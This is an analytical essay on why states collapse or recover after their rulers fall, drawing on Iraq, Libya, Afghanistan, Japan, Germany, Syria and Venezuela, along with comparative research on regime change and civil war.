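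Bremer and Slocombe planned a new army of about 40,000 men, which would take more than two years to train. They designed it to defend Iraq against foreign countries. When commanders first sent some of its soldiers to fight insurgents, the men refused.

### Services and the insurgency

Opinions differ on how much the purge hurt public services. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who commanded the coalition forces from the summer of 2003, called its impact devastating and said it had eliminated the government's capacity. Andy Bearpark, the CPA's director of operations, told the Iraq Inquiry he doubted the effects were as severe as critics claimed, though he admitted he had no evidence.

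Power output suggests that Sanchez overstated the damage. RAND reports that electricity generation was above its pre-war level by October 2003, though it then fell slightly below that level because of old equipment and attacks on the grid. Public health spending also rose steeply. These gains relied heavily on foreign staff, money and contractors, so they don't show that the ministries had recovered. SIGIR found that the loss of experienced officials limited what the ministries could contribute to reconstruction, which seems the fairer measure of the purge's damage.

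Foreign advisers were a weak substitute for the missing managers. CPA advisers ran the ministries until Iraqi ministers took over in the late summer of 2003. The US government never filled more than half of the CPA's middle and junior posts, and most of those who came stayed three to six months. Few spoke Arabic or had helped rebuild a country before. An Iraqi director general who had joined the party to get promoted would often have known more about his ministry than the adviser who replaced him.

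The link between the orders and the insurgency is plausible but hard to measure. David Petraeus, who commanded the American division in Mosul, believed that dissolving the army had created tens, perhaps hundreds, of thousands of enemies. According to the Iraq Inquiry, another American general, Raymond Odierno, told a British envoy that decisions from Baghdad that alienated local people got his soldiers killed. The Middle East Institute says the purge deepened a sense of exclusion among Sunni Arabs, the minority that had dominated Saddam's state. Many of them joined the insurgency, which made the Shi'ite-led government trust Sunnis even less.

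The orders seem to have enlarged an insurgency that would have started without them, by giving trained men with weapons a reason to join it or at least ignore it. Abizaid predicted a guerrilla war in the first week of April, six weeks before either order. Looters had taken thousands of tons of ammunition from unguarded depots, and insurgents probably used some of it in roadside bombs. Insurgent groups also paid young men to carry out attacks, and nobody knows how many of those recruits were former soldiers.

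### Libya under Gaddafi

Gaddafi took power in a coup in 1969 and ruled for 42 years. In 1972 he made membership of a political party punishable by death. In 1977 he declared Libya a "state of the masses", supposedly governed by local congresses open to every adult, and in 1979 he gave up his last formal office. In practice he and his relatives made the important decisions, and networks of revolutionary committees watched everyone else.

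This arrangement protected Gaddafi because no party could produce a rival and he held no office to be voted out of. It also left no vice-president, party leadership or cabinet with the standing to take over when he fell. Libya had civil servants, schools and hospitals, but the people who ran them had spent decades avoiding initiative because Gaddafi created, merged and moved ministries as he wished.

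Iraq's regular army was large and had a national reputation, but Muammar Gaddafi treated Libya's as a threat. After several coup attempts, he kept it short of equipment and gave the best weapons to special brigades, some commanded by his sons. When the uprising started in February 2011, many army units in the east changed sides or dispersed, and volunteers organised by town did much of the fighting against him. The special brigades fought for Gaddafi and collapsed with him, so Libya had no national force when rebels killed him in October 2011.

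Libya therefore started again with a transitional council formed during the war, and with hundreds of armed groups. The council had foreign recognition and access to oil money, but it commanded few of the fighters who had won the war. Libyans still elected a national congress peacefully in July 2012, which is good evidence that they wanted a state. But the congress had no force of its own to carry out its decisions.

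### Militias, exclusion and the split

Libya's new authorities tried to absorb the militias by paying them. The interior and defence ministries set up umbrella bodies and put fighters on the state payroll, usually in whole units under their existing commanders. The pay gave young men a strong reason to sign up, and by common estimates the number registered as revolutionaries grew to several times the number who had fought.

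The salaries made the commanders stronger. Because the commanders controlled who received the public money, their men were loyal to them and had little loyalty to the ministries. In October 2013, armed men from a group with official status seized Libya's prime minister, Ali Zeidan, from his hotel and held him for several hours. A government that relies on such forces has security staff and a budget but cannot count on its orders being obeyed. This is worse than having an empty ministry, because the people on the payroll will fight to stay on it.

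Militias also helped decide who could hold office. In the spring of 2013, armed groups surrounded the foreign and justice ministries to demand a purge of Gaddafi-era officials. In May the congress passed a political isolation law that barred from office people who had held a wide range of senior posts at any time since 1969. Mohammed Magariaf, the congress's president, had defected in 1980 and spent three decades in opposition, but he resigned because the law covered his earlier service as an ambassador.

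Two months before the vote, ICTJ had named Libya among the countries that should learn from Iraq and avoid crippling themselves with a purge. The Libyan law repeated Iraq's main mistake of judging people by the posts they had held. It may have done more harm for each person removed, because Libya had far fewer experienced administrators than Iraq and some of the people the law excluded had helped lead the revolution.

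Libya split a year later. Khalifa Haftar, a former general, began a military campaign in the east in May 2014. Voters elected a new parliament in June on a low turnout. Rival militias then fought over Tripoli's airport, and the winning side revived the old congress. The new parliament moved to Tobruk, in the far east of the country, and repealed the isolation law in 2015. By then Libya had two parliaments, two governments and two sets of allied militias.

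The law was only one cause of this. Haftar's campaign, disputes between towns and foreign support for both sides also contributed, and Haftar's forces later besieged Tripoli for over a year, until June 2020. But the law gave the people it excluded reason to believe that the new state had no place for them, when nobody was strong enough to enforce a settlement they rejected.

The division has lasted in some form ever since. Ncube (2026) reports in *Libya's Rival Camps Sign a Roadmap With Haftar Inside It* that the two camps agreed on 30 August 2026 to hold elections within 24 months. Some caution about this promise is warranted, because Libya last held a parliamentary election in 2014 and a plan for a national vote collapsed in December 2021.

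### The central bank and the oil company

Libya's central bank and National Oil Corporation kept working through most of the turmoil. Both predated the worst of Gaddafi's experiments or had survived them because he needed oil money. They had trained staff, long-standing foreign partners and a simple job that everyone depended on. The oil company sold crude, the revenue went to the central bank in Tripoli, and the bank paid public salaries on both sides of the front line.

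Foreign recognition protected Libya's central bank and national oil company as much as their own competence did. After the 2014 split, the eastern authorities set up a rival oil company and a rival central bank. International buyers and banks kept dealing with the original institutions in Tripoli, and the UN Security Council had banned oil exports that the recognised government hadn't approved. When the eastern oil company tried to ship 650,000 barrels in April 2016, the UN blacklisted the tanker, and it had to return its cargo to western Libya. The eastern bank issued its own banknotes, printed in Russia, but never got the oil revenue.

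Having only one recognised oil seller prevented Libya's two governments from funding a war with separate oil sales, but it also gave everyone a reason to fight over the surviving oil company. Armed groups and Haftar's forces repeatedly shut down fields and ports to demand a larger share of the money. In 2022 the Tripoli government replaced the company's long-serving chairman in what looked like a bargain with Haftar.

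Libya's central bank nearly broke down in August 2024. Gunmen abducted the head of its IT department, and a council in Tripoli tried to replace Sadiq al-Kabir, who had been governor since 2011. He fled abroad, and the eastern authorities stopped most oil production in protest. A UN-brokered deal appointed Naji Issa as governor that September and allowed production to resume.

Issa made some progress toward reunification. Domat (2026), in *Naji Mohamed Issa Belqasem*, interviewed him in October 2026 about reuniting the bank and the country's first unified budget since 2013. Nine days after the interview appeared, Global Arab Network's *Libyan Parliament Replaces Central Bank Governor* (2026) reported that parliament's leaders had accepted Issa's resignation and named a temporary successor. Libnanews' *Banque centrale : le Parlement libyen nomme Abu Khazam* (2026) reported that parliament then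 elected Fawzi Abu Khazam on 2 November and that he took over on 8 November.

The foreign support that had kept the bank running now looked less secure. Africa Intelligence's *US Treasury suspends dollar transactions with Libya's central bank* (2026) reported on 5 November that the suspension followed US Federal Reserve concern about a lack of transparency in the appointment. Oil trades in dollars, so a long suspension would stop the bank from doing its main job. The Libyan case is good evidence both that outside recognition can keep an institution going when the state around it splits and that such an institution can fail if outsiders lose confidence in it.

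A bank and an oil company also can't replace a state. They brought in money for salaries, fuel subsidies and militias, but neither could maintain roads or settle land disputes. The steady income may have reduced the pressure on politicians to reunite, since both camps could live off it without governing well.

### Two dams above Derna

In Libya, work that produced no revenue could be delayed for years, as it was in Derna, a port in the east. A Yugoslav company built two dams in the valley above the city in the 1970s to hold back floods. In 2007, Gaddafi's government hired a Turkish firm to repair them. According to Libya's chief prosecutor, work began only in late 2010 and stopped within months, when the uprising started.

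Nobody finished the work on the dams in the next 12 years. Libya's state auditors reported in 2021 that the dams had not been maintained, even though the government had set aside more than $2 million for it in 2012 and 2013. A Libyan hydrologist published a warning in 2022 that a large flood would be catastrophic for Derna. On paper, Libya had a ministry responsible for water, a budget and expert advice. But Haftar's forces controlled Derna while the recognised government sat in Tripoli, and no authority could send engineers to the valley and make sure they finished the work.

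A storm burst both dams on the night of 10 September 2023, and the water swept whole districts into the sea. Officials confirmed over 4,000 deaths, and thousands more people were missing. The head of the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency, said that a normally functioning weather service could have issued warnings in time for an evacuation. A Libyan court later convicted 12 officials.

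The rainfall was extraordinary, and even well-maintained dams of that design might have failed. But proper maintenance would have required regular inspections by engineers, and an authority that knew the dams were unsafe could have planned an evacuation. The lack of such an authority was easy to overlook because the dams looked the same from the city for 12 years. Libyans noticed quickly when salaries stopped or petrol ran short, and powerful people acted to restore them, but those people lost nothing immediately when the dam repair crew failed to return.

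### Destroyed institutions and missing ones

Iraq had institutions before 2003, and parts of them survived the collapse. Engineers still knew how to run the refineries, a computer manager had the ration list, and soldiers queued to register for pay. An occupying government with more troops and a better plan could have saved much of what remained cheaply, by guarding a few dozen buildings, keeping soldiers on the payroll and suspending officials until someone reviewed their cases. This would not have guaranteed peace, because Iraqis also disagreed about who should rule. When the jihadist group Islamic State attacked Mosul in June 2014, several divisions of the rebuilt army fled from a much smaller force.

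Libya had few established institutions to protect in 2011. Gaddafi had kept political parties, a constitution and a strong national army from developing, so Libyans had to create them while armed groups competed for control. These groups raced to be the first into each new ministry or security force. The central bank and the national oil company were exceptions because they already had staff, records and foreign partners when he fell, but even they have spent much of the time since resisting takeover attempts.

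## Why did the Afghan state fall when its foreign support left?

In early 2021 Afghanistan had ministries, a central bank, an elected president and, on paper, about 300,000 soldiers and police. Looting and purges had broken up institutions like these in Iraq, and Gaddafi had kept Libya from building many of them. Afghanistan's were intact, but foreigners paid for most of their work and did the army's hardest technical jobs. As the foreigners left, the Taliban, an Islamist movement ousted by an American-led invasion in 2001, captured 33 of the country's 34 provinces in ten days.

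The fullest account comes from the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the American watchdog for the rebuilding effort. SIGAR closed on 31 January 2026 and its website went offline, so the Modern War Institute posted a copy of its last report.

### A state that ran on outside supplies

Between 2002 and mid-2021, the US Congress appropriated $144.7 billion to rebuild Afghanistan. SIGAR's *Final Report* (2025) explains that rebuilding often meant creating kinds of institutions the country had never had, and that Afghans could not sustain them.

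The World Bank's *South Asia Economic Focus* put foreign grants at 45% of Afghan GDP and 75% of public spending. 1TV News reported that the government spent $11 billion a year and raised $2.5 billion. Without donors, it would have had to collect more than four times as much revenue or cut spending by about three-quarters.

The armed forces depended on outsiders at least as heavily, as these figures from SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) show.

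| What foreigners provided | Before they withdrew it | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| American airstrikes | 7,423 in 2019 | 1,631 in 2020, almost half of them in the first two months |
| Aircraft maintenance | At least 60% of the work on most types | 60% of Black Hawk helicopters grounded within months |
| Helicopter repairs | Within 24 hours, in Afghanistan | Weeks or months, in Dubai |
| Records of military supplies | A database that contractors controlled | Afghan staff had almost no way to read it |

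Afghans knew the Soviet-made Mi-17 helicopter and did most of its maintenance themselves, and advisers expected them to do all of it by 2019. But after Russia annexed Crimea, spare parts became hard to get and the United States wanted to stop using Russian equipment. It began replacing the Mi-17s with Black Hawks, which are more complex, and this delayed the air force's expected self-sufficiency until at least 2030. The Mi-17 would have been a better choice for an air force that had to operate without foreign support, because its own mechanics could repair it.

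Contractors kept the supply database closed because American officials feared corruption, and units in the field used paper records that nobody had linked to it. A former interior ministry official told SIGAR that the ministry had what it needed but didn't know where it was.

The Afghan forces' dependence on American support was easy to miss. American advisers had to win battles as well as train Afghans, so they often supplied the air support, medical evacuation and logistics themselves. The best rating any Afghan unit could earn during the handover of security was "independent with advisors". According to one senior official, President Ashraf Ghani heard that his forces ran 95% of their operations independently and assumed this included supplies. He learned otherwise only in the final months.

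The army did face some realistic tests. In 2015, less than a year after NATO's combat mission ended, the Taliban captured the city of Kunduz, and American forces helped the army retake it. Their help encouraged President Ghani to believe that Washington would always step in.

American planners never allowed enough time for the Afghans to learn to manage alone. An official who helped design the Afghan army recalled that American troops were supposed to leave by 2004, according to CBS News' *20-year U.S. effort in Afghanistan "marked by many failures"*, an article on SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021).

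The Afghan army was therefore not a separate backup. Without its foreign suppliers, it would have lost its air cover, most of its aircraft repairs, its inventory and much of its budget. It had people and legal authority, but it could not have replaced the foreign forces as planned.

### From the Doha agreement to the fall of Kabul

On 29 February 2020, the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha under which all American troops and contractors would leave within 14 months. The Taliban promised not to let anyone use Afghanistan to threaten the United States, and to open peace talks with the Afghan government, which was not a party to the agreement. Under American pressure, the government released 5,000 Taliban prisoners in exchange for 1,000 of its own people, and many of the freed Taliban went back to fighting.

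Ghani's officials thought the American withdrawal would happen only if the Taliban kept its promises, and many expected the next US president to cancel it. Instead, Joe Biden announced on 14 April 2021 that all American troops would be out by 11 September. Ghani published a national security strategy on 26 July, three weeks before Kabul fell.

Three-quarters of the American-contracted aircraft mechanics left between April and June. The Afghan air force was then carrying out about 16 airstrikes a day, and its aircraft were at least 25% overdue for scheduled maintenance. It also had to deliver food and ammunition to hundreds of scattered outposts because the Taliban had cut the roads. The army's commandos carried supplies for 72 hours but spent much longer defending checkpoints. Soldiers under siege in one district of Ghazni province drank rainwater.

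The Taliban often took these outposts without attacking them. Its commanders telephoned the officers inside, or sent village elders to tell them that no reinforcements were coming. In Laghman province, talks over seven outposts lasted ten days, and at least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons in return for safe passage.

Surrenders also spread from one unit to the next. A former senior official said the Taliban offered unpaid policemen a pardon and 5,000 afghanis for the journey home. When the police left, soldiers nearby assumed the police had made a deal, feared a massacre and ran. Each surrender made the next outpost harder to defend and the Taliban's warnings more believable.

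The first provincial capital fell on 6 August. By 15 August, when the Taliban reached Kabul, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The army chief had just presented a plan to rebuild them that would have taken more than four months. A squadron commander had arrived in the capital on 14 August with 12 attack helicopters and 17 pilots, ready to defend it. Ghani then fled to Uzbekistan, and anyone who could fly an aircraft left too. The corps in Helmand fought on for two days until it received an order to stop.

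### Dependence, corruption, morale or politics?

SIGAR's 2022 interim report called the withdrawal of American troops and contractors the "single most important factor" in the army's collapse, as VOA reported. The final version lists six short-term and eight long-term causes. The Pentagon and the State Department mostly refused to answer questions, so much of the evidence comes from former Afghan officials, who had good reasons to blame Washington or one another.

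Many blamed corruption, especially "ghost soldiers", invented or absent men whose pay went to their commanders. Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, claimed at least 80% of the 300,000 troops were ghosts. General Sami Sadat, who commanded in Helmand, said a computerised payroll had solved the problem in the army. SIGAR audited 175,195 payroll records and found about 8,100 duplicate or invalid identity numbers, or less than 5%.

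Based on the audit, 80% looks too high for the army, but the audit couldn't detect real people who had stopped turning up, and COVID had ended the spot checks that might have caught them. The problem was probably much worse in the police. A former interior minister could find only 6,000 of the 17,000 local police on his payroll. In Kandahar, one official reportedly believed that 14,000 police were defending the city, then discovered just before the end that there were 700.

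Ghani's way of governing also weakened the state. He and two close aides, none of whom had a security background, made many military decisions, and officials learned not to bring him bad news. A provincial police chief told SIGAR that the ministry's instructions were impossible to follow, "so we had to lie to them". In 2020, Ghani's national security adviser replaced about 100 of the 364 district police chiefs, often with young soldiers who knew nobody in their new districts. The analyst Timor Sharan argues that this wrecked local resistance, because the police did most of the fighting in the last 18 months.

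Some of this centralisation was an attempt to fix the corruption. After a $200 million fuel scandal, Ghani moved large contracts into a new procurement authority that he chaired. The defence ministry then awarded only 49 of the 108 contracts it had planned for 2018 and 2019. Officials in Kabul also switched one corps from local firewood to coal because coal was cheap, but Black Hawks had to fly the coal to the checkpoints. The reform may have reduced theft, but it made every unit's supplies depend on one office.

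However, corruption and centralisation don't easily explain the timing. Both were already serious in 2019, when Afghan officials say the army was retaking territory with American air support. The big change after that was the withdrawal of foreign help. Morale changed at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Soldiers had seen the American presence as protection and as a guarantee that Kabul would pay them.

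Morale collapsed partly because soldiers judged correctly that they would not be resupplied. A soldier with no water and little ammunition, who knew the helicopters weren't flying, had good reason to accept an amnesty. The Taliban's strategy also worked because the army couldn't resupply its troops. The Taliban isolated outposts, seized border crossings, which cost the government customs revenue, and took much of the north while the army was concentrating on the south. An army that could resupply its outposts might still have lost, but probably not in ten days.

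The main challenge to this explanation is that Mohammad Najibullah's Soviet-backed government survived for three years after Soviet troops withdrew in 1989. The historian Thomas Barfield attributes this largely to Najibullah's leadership, which he contrasts with Ghani's. Leadership does seem to have mattered, but the government also depended on the money, fuel and weapons that Moscow kept sending until the end of 1991, and it fell the following April.

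Dependence on foreign support best explains why the state fell when it did. Corruption and Ghani's politics help explain why it was still so dependent after 20 years, and why so few people would risk their lives for it. Several former American officials told SIGAR that success may never have been possible at any price. If they are right, an attempt to make the same state self-sufficient would have failed too, and a smaller, cheaper state would have been a better aim.

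### A successor that was ready

The Taliban already had much of what it needed to govern. It had an army, "shadow" provincial officials and courts that settled disputes faster than the state's corrupt ones. Many rural Afghans also accepted its claim to be fighting foreigners and a corrupt government. No other group was as ready. Former warlords had promised to raise militias, but they had far fewer fighters than they claimed, and Kabul gave them little help because it feared a civil war.

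The Taliban named an interim government on 7 September 2021. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Government Collapsed* (2022) found that the Taliban had dissolved several ministries and installed their own members in many senior posts but had kept most lower-ranking civil servants. The central bank and the finance, health and economy ministries were still doing some of their basic work. In Iraq, by contrast, the occupiers dismissed many experienced managers.

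The civil service outlasted the army, though the same donors had paid for both. One likely reason is that the Taliban had its own soldiers but needed clerks. The civil service also depended less on foreign technicians than the army did, although it still depended on foreign money.

### Frozen reserves and missing aid

The Taliban took over the central bank's offices and staff but couldn't reach about $9 billion of the bank's reserves, which were abroad. Donors stopped most aid at once, banks lost much of their access to foreign payments, and both dollars and afghanis ran short. The Afghan Studies Center cites a World Bank finding that the economy shrank by about 20% in 2021. The UN warned that 14 million people, more than a third of the population, could face acute food insecurity.

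Foreign governments stopped paying the Afghan state, but they went on funding hospitals, food and health workers' wages, largely through aid organisations. In April 2023, SIGAR (2023) told Congress that the amount of American assistance had changed little since before the withdrawal. The foreign funding kept clinics open but left them dependent on donors.

The United States cut off nearly all of this aid in 2025. According to RFE/RL, the State Department said it was time for the Taliban itself to look after the Afghan people. That July, SIGAR was preparing a report on how the Taliban had diverted American aid and how much of it had gone to administrative costs (SIGAR 2025).

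About $7 billion of the reserves were in American banks. In February 2022 President Biden froze them and set aside $3.5 billion for the Afghan Fund, a Swiss-based body meant to help Afghans without going through the Taliban. Families of people killed in the 11 September 2001 attacks have been seeking the rest in court. In October 2026, the attorneys general of 30 states asked the Supreme Court to review the case, according to Ariana News' *Thirty US states seek access to Afghan assets for 9/11 victims* (2026). In *Do Afghan lives matter?*, Niland (2026) was still calling on the Afghan Fund to recapitalise the central bank.

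There were good reasons not to give the Taliban, who had taken power by force, billions of dollars in reserves held abroad, but those reserves also supported the savings and imports of Afghans who had no say. Keeping reserves abroad protects them from looters and a failing ruler, but it lets the host country decide who the rightful owner is. A country relying on such reserves for its recovery would need an agreement in advance on who could draw on them after a collapse, and for what. Afghanistan's agreement would probably have had to cover food imports and bank withdrawals regardless of who held Kabul.

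### Order without rights

Many Afghans gained from the end of the fighting. When American bombing and night raids mostly stopped in 2020, residents of Wardak province told the journalist Andrew Quilty that they were very happy and no longer felt like prisoners in their homes. The Taliban's victory extended that relief to much of the country.

After their victory, the Taliban took away rights that Afghans had gained since 2001. They barred girls from secondary school in 2021 and women from universities in 2022. Taliban fighters killed some former soldiers, including some who had surrendered, and other former soldiers went into hiding. Niland argues that women and girls in particular suffer from failed policies, including the delay in recapitalising the bank.

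Afghans disagree about whether their country has recovered. A farmer who can work his fields again may think it has, while his daughter, who can't go to school, may not. Neither has been able to vote on Taliban rule. The republic's claim to public acceptance was also weak, since turnout in its last presidential election, in 2019, was just under 10%.

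## Why do some states recover quickly after their rulers fall?

The Taliban kept most of Afghanistan's lower-ranking civil servants, and victors elsewhere have kept more. The Americans who occupied Japan in 1945 governed through its national ministries, and the Allies in western Germany restarted public life through local government. Syria's rebels took over President Bashar al-Assad's civil service in December 2024. In Venezuela, American forces seized the president in January 2026 and left almost all of the rest of the government in place.

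Within each country, some things recovered faster than others. Banks can reopen in days, but peace can take years, and a government that people accept may take even longer.

### Japan kept its ministries

On 15 August 1945, Emperor Hirohito announced Japan's surrender on the radio, and most Japanese people heard his voice for the first time. The broadcast told soldiers and officials that the war was over, and the order came from someone whose authority they recognised. Iraqis waited for a similar broadcast in 2003. Within about two months of Hirohito's announcement, the forces in Japan's home islands had disarmed under their own officers. The army and navy ministries then became demobilisation offices, and their staff helped bring home more than six million soldiers and civilians from overseas.

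General Douglas MacArthur, who ran the occupation of Japan, sent most of his orders to the cabinet, and the ministries carried them out. The occupation disbanded the armed forces, and at the end of 1947 it broke up the Home Ministry, which had controlled the police and local government. But the economic ministries survived with most of their staff.

Japan's working ministries did not spare people hardship. City rations arrived late and short, prices rose many times over, and the United States had to ship in food. But the ministries still had the ration registers and the staff to distribute what arrived, so the main problem was a lack of food. Japan regained its sovereignty in 1952.

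### Western Germany began with its town halls

The Allies arrested Germany's last leaders on 23 May 1945 and divided the country into zones, leaving local officials without a national government above them. But town halls still held the registers and ran the waterworks. The Catholic and Protestant churches had kept their own staff and buildings through 12 years of Nazi rule, and their charities handed out food and clothing.

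The Allies also looked for officials whom the Nazis had dismissed. Konrad Adenauer had been mayor of Cologne until 1933. American officers put him back in office in 1945, and four years later he became West Germany's first chancellor. This worked partly because Nazi rule lasted only 12 years, so an official dismissed at 45 in 1933 was 57 when it ended. Gaddafi ruled Libya for 42 years, and an official dismissed at that age when he took power would have been 87 when he fell.

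Germans rebuilt their government from the towns upwards. The American zone had state governments by the autumn of 1945 and held local elections in January 1946, and the Federal Republic followed in 1949. Meanwhile, the Allied armies supplied food and kept order, and people in some cities still went hungry in the winter of 1946–47. Germany is a good example of a country rebuilding through its local institutions, but it is weak evidence that those institutions could have managed alone.

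### Syria had a government in waiting

Syria's rebels, like the Taliban, already had experience of governing. Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), the Islamist group that led the offensive against Assad, had run the north-western region of Idlib since 2017 through a civilian administration with its own ministries, courts and tax collectors. When HTS reached Damascus on 8 December 2024, its leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, ordered fighters to keep away from public institutions, which he left under Assad's prime minister until the handover. On 10 December the head of the Idlib administration became Syria's caretaker prime minister.

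His ministers had run only a small territory, but they inherited a national civil service that was mostly still there. However, the caretaker finance minister said that about 400,000 of the 1.3 million names on the payroll belonged to people who never came to work.

Assad's soldiers, by contrast, took off their uniforms and went home, much as Saddam's had. In January 2025 the new authorities formally dissolved the army, the security services and the Ba'ath Party. Former soldiers could hand in their weapons in exchange for temporary papers, but few got their jobs back.

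In March 2025, armed groups linked to Assad attacked the new security forces near the coast. Reprisals followed, mostly against Alawites, Assad's own minority, and UN investigators counted about 1,400 deaths. Four months later, Druze and Bedouin groups fought each other in the southern province of Sweida. Syria had avoided the looting of ministries seen in Iraq, but like Iraq it had excluded former soldiers who were still armed. Unlike in Japan, the forces responsible for keeping order had also fought on one side of a civil war.

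*Two years after Assad's fall, Syria weighs gains and challenges ahead* (Sheikh Ali and Lin, 2026) describes both progress and problems in December 2026. Millions of people have returned, an interim parliament has met and Western countries have eased sanctions. In late August the Syrian Democratic Forces, which had controlled the north-east, dissolved as an independent army after agreeing to join the state. But violence still breaks out, foreign forces still make incursions and living costs are high. Brookings' *Assessing Syria's fragile transition* (2026) also describes signs of strain. *Digesting the state*, an article in the magazine Syria in Transition, sums up Western criticism of al-Sharaa's government, including for making opaque decisions and cutting subsidies before new jobs have arrived.

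### Venezuela lost one man

American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife in Caracas on 3 January 2026 and flew them to the United States. Venezuela's supreme court told the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, to take over, and the armed forces recognised her. The National Assembly, which her brother led, swore her in two days later. The ruling party, the ministries and the state oil company stayed in place.

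An expert quoted in RUSI's *From Iran to Venezuela, Trump toys with 'in-and-out' military options* (2026) called in-and-out intervention a low-cost model of regime change, without the troops, nation-building and financial aid of earlier interventions. It costs less because the old state keeps running. Venezuela avoided the gap in command that opened in Iraq and Libya.

It is doubtful that Venezuela has recovered. After the 2024 election, the opposition published tally sheets showing that its candidate had beaten Maduro by a wide margin, but the raid did not put that candidate in office. By April, according to the IPS opinion article *Regime Change* (2026), the government in Caracas had little choice but to do largely as Washington wanted. A government that answers to a foreign power may keep basic services running without winning public acceptance.

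After the raid in Venezuela, the political scientist Alexander Downes, quoted by the think tank Defense Priorities, warned that an immediate success can become a long-term failure, as it did in Iran. The CIA helped to overthrow Iran's elected leader in 1953 and gave the shah near-absolute power, but a revolution overthrew the shah in 1979 (Fortune, 2026). The Iranian coup could have been judged a success for 25 years, so a few months is too short a time to judge the outcome in Venezuela.

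### What usually follows a fallen ruler

*Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, records how all 280 dictatorships that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people began and ended. More than half of those that broke down gave way to another dictatorship. Democracy followed nearly three-quarters of the breakdowns that came through elections or rule changes by insiders, but fewer than one in five of those brought about by force, such as coups, uprisings or invasions.

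More than 80% of personal dictatorships, in which one man controls policy and appointments, ended by force. Geddes and colleagues suggest that a lack of institutions is part of the reason. A personal dictator has no strong party or professional army that could survive his rule and protect him afterwards. After losing power, 69% of these rulers faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% of rulers from dominant parties. Personal dictators therefore have good reason to refuse a deal to leave office, which makes their opponents more likely to use force. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) later found that dictators who share decisions with others tend to negotiate their exit.

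This fits Libya well. Assad's Syria, which Geddes and colleagues classed as a hybrid with a dominant party, had more developed state institutions beneath the ruler. But the percentages are raw proportions, not adjusted for wealth or earlier conflict. They also measure whether democracy followed, which is different from whether the state recovered, since a new dictatorship may still provide services such as pensions.

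Peic and Reiter, in *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, studied when removing another country's government leads to civil war. They used a statistical model suited to rare events and followed each country for five years after the change. Regime change imposed from abroad made civil war more likely when it came with a war between states and when the foreigners replaced political institutions as well as the leader. Both conditions were "virtually necessary" for it to cause a civil war but not sufficient, since Japan and Germany met both and had no civil war.

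*The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change* (Reiter 2011) reports that foreign-imposed regime change after a war between states made civil war eight times more likely. If a country normally had a hypothetical 2% chance of civil war each year, its chance over five years would be about 10%. At eight times the annual risk, it would be about 58%.

Downes has counted cases over about two centuries, and according to Al Majalla's *American-led regime change is usually disastrous*, he found that a third of all regime changes forced from outside led to civil war within ten years. That is about 4% a year, much lower than in the previous example, partly because his count includes cases without a war between states, where Peic and Reiter found little danger. In *Catastrophic Success*, he blames beaten armies that scatter with their weapons and new leaders who have to please both a foreign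 sponsor and their own people. Keeping the army together would help with the first problem but do little for a leader in Rodríguez's position.

These results support caution about replacing institutions, but the link with civil war is less certain than the eightfold figure implies. Peic and Reiter found no significant link when they used another research team's measure of imposed institutional change.

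### Militias and the few states that collapse

Most of these ruptures stop well short of state collapse. One group of political scientists counted 17 collapses between 1960 and 2007. They examined the causes of 15, leaving out Iraq in 2003 and Afghanistan in 2001 because foreign invasion had played such a large part. They compared each collapsed state with a similar fragile state that had survived a serious crisis, and then with itself at other times of crisis.

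No single condition was present in every collapse. The closest to a warning sign was unofficial militias, armed groups that answer to a ruler or politician outside the regular forces. The first comparison came out like this:

| | Collapsed | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Unofficial militias | 9 | 1 |
| No unofficial militias | 6 | 14 |

The exception was Sudan in 1992. The nine-in-ten figure overstates the real risk from militias because the researchers chose a sample in which half the countries had collapsed. Armed politics led to collapse mostly when combined with other problems, such as extreme poverty, falling government revenue or rivalry between political factions. Repressive governments that lost foreign aid were also vulnerable, as Zaire and Somalia were after the Cold War.

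An earlier theory held that rulers bring down their own states by deliberately weakening the bureaucracy and the army, as Gaddafi did. The comparison did not support this theory, but its method can't establish causes, and with only 15 collapses it could miss a real effect. Weakening institutions may still make recovery harder, even if it doesn't make collapse more likely.

### Wealth, soldiers and neighbours

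Surviving institutions are only one difference between the countries that recovered and the ones that didn't.

| | Japan | Western Germany | Iraq | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy beforehand | Industrial | Industrial | Oil, under sanctions | Ruined by civil war |
| Deep sectarian or ethnic divisions | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign army in charge | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foreign states backing armed rivals | No | No | Yes | Yes |
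| Civil service | Mostly kept | Kept locally | Purged at the top | Mostly kept |

Japan and Germany were nearly destitute in 1945, so their earlier wealth helped them mainly through their people, who included millions of engineers, accountants and skilled workers able to rebuild a factory or an office from memory. Syria was far poorer, but its ministries kept running, so a country doesn't need to be rich to keep its administration. To recover its prosperity, it probably needs skilled people and foreign customers.

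The number of occupying soldiers explains less than people often assume. Japan had about six foreign soldiers for every 1,000 people at the end of 1945, and Iraq had about seven in 2003. Peic and Reiter could not confirm that occupation troops make civil war more likely. Of the 15 countries they added to their analysis that foreign armies had occupied around the time of the Second World War, only Yugoslavia had a civil war. Spending is no better an explanation. By 2006, the United States had spent about as much on Iraq, adjusted for inflation, as it spent on Germany between 1946 and 1952, and almost twice as much as on Japan.

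Ethnic conflict is a more plausible explanation. Much of the killing in Iraq and Syria followed sectarian lines, and Japan and western Germany had no comparable divisions. But Peic and Reiter controlled for ethnic diversity and still found the effect of war and institutional change, so ethnic divisions are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Rule by an ethnic minority did not help explain the 15 collapses either.

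Total defeat probably helped too. Japanese and German people had little doubt that their governments had lost, and Reiter notes that they embraced the new regimes. Many Iraqis were glad to be rid of Saddam but did not accept that the Americans had beaten them. Foreign powers mattered as well. No outside power was arming insurgents in Japan, and the growing rivalry with the Soviet Union gave Washington a reason to keep paying for recovery. In Libya and Syria, several foreign governments armed rival sides.

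### How much credit do surviving institutions deserve?

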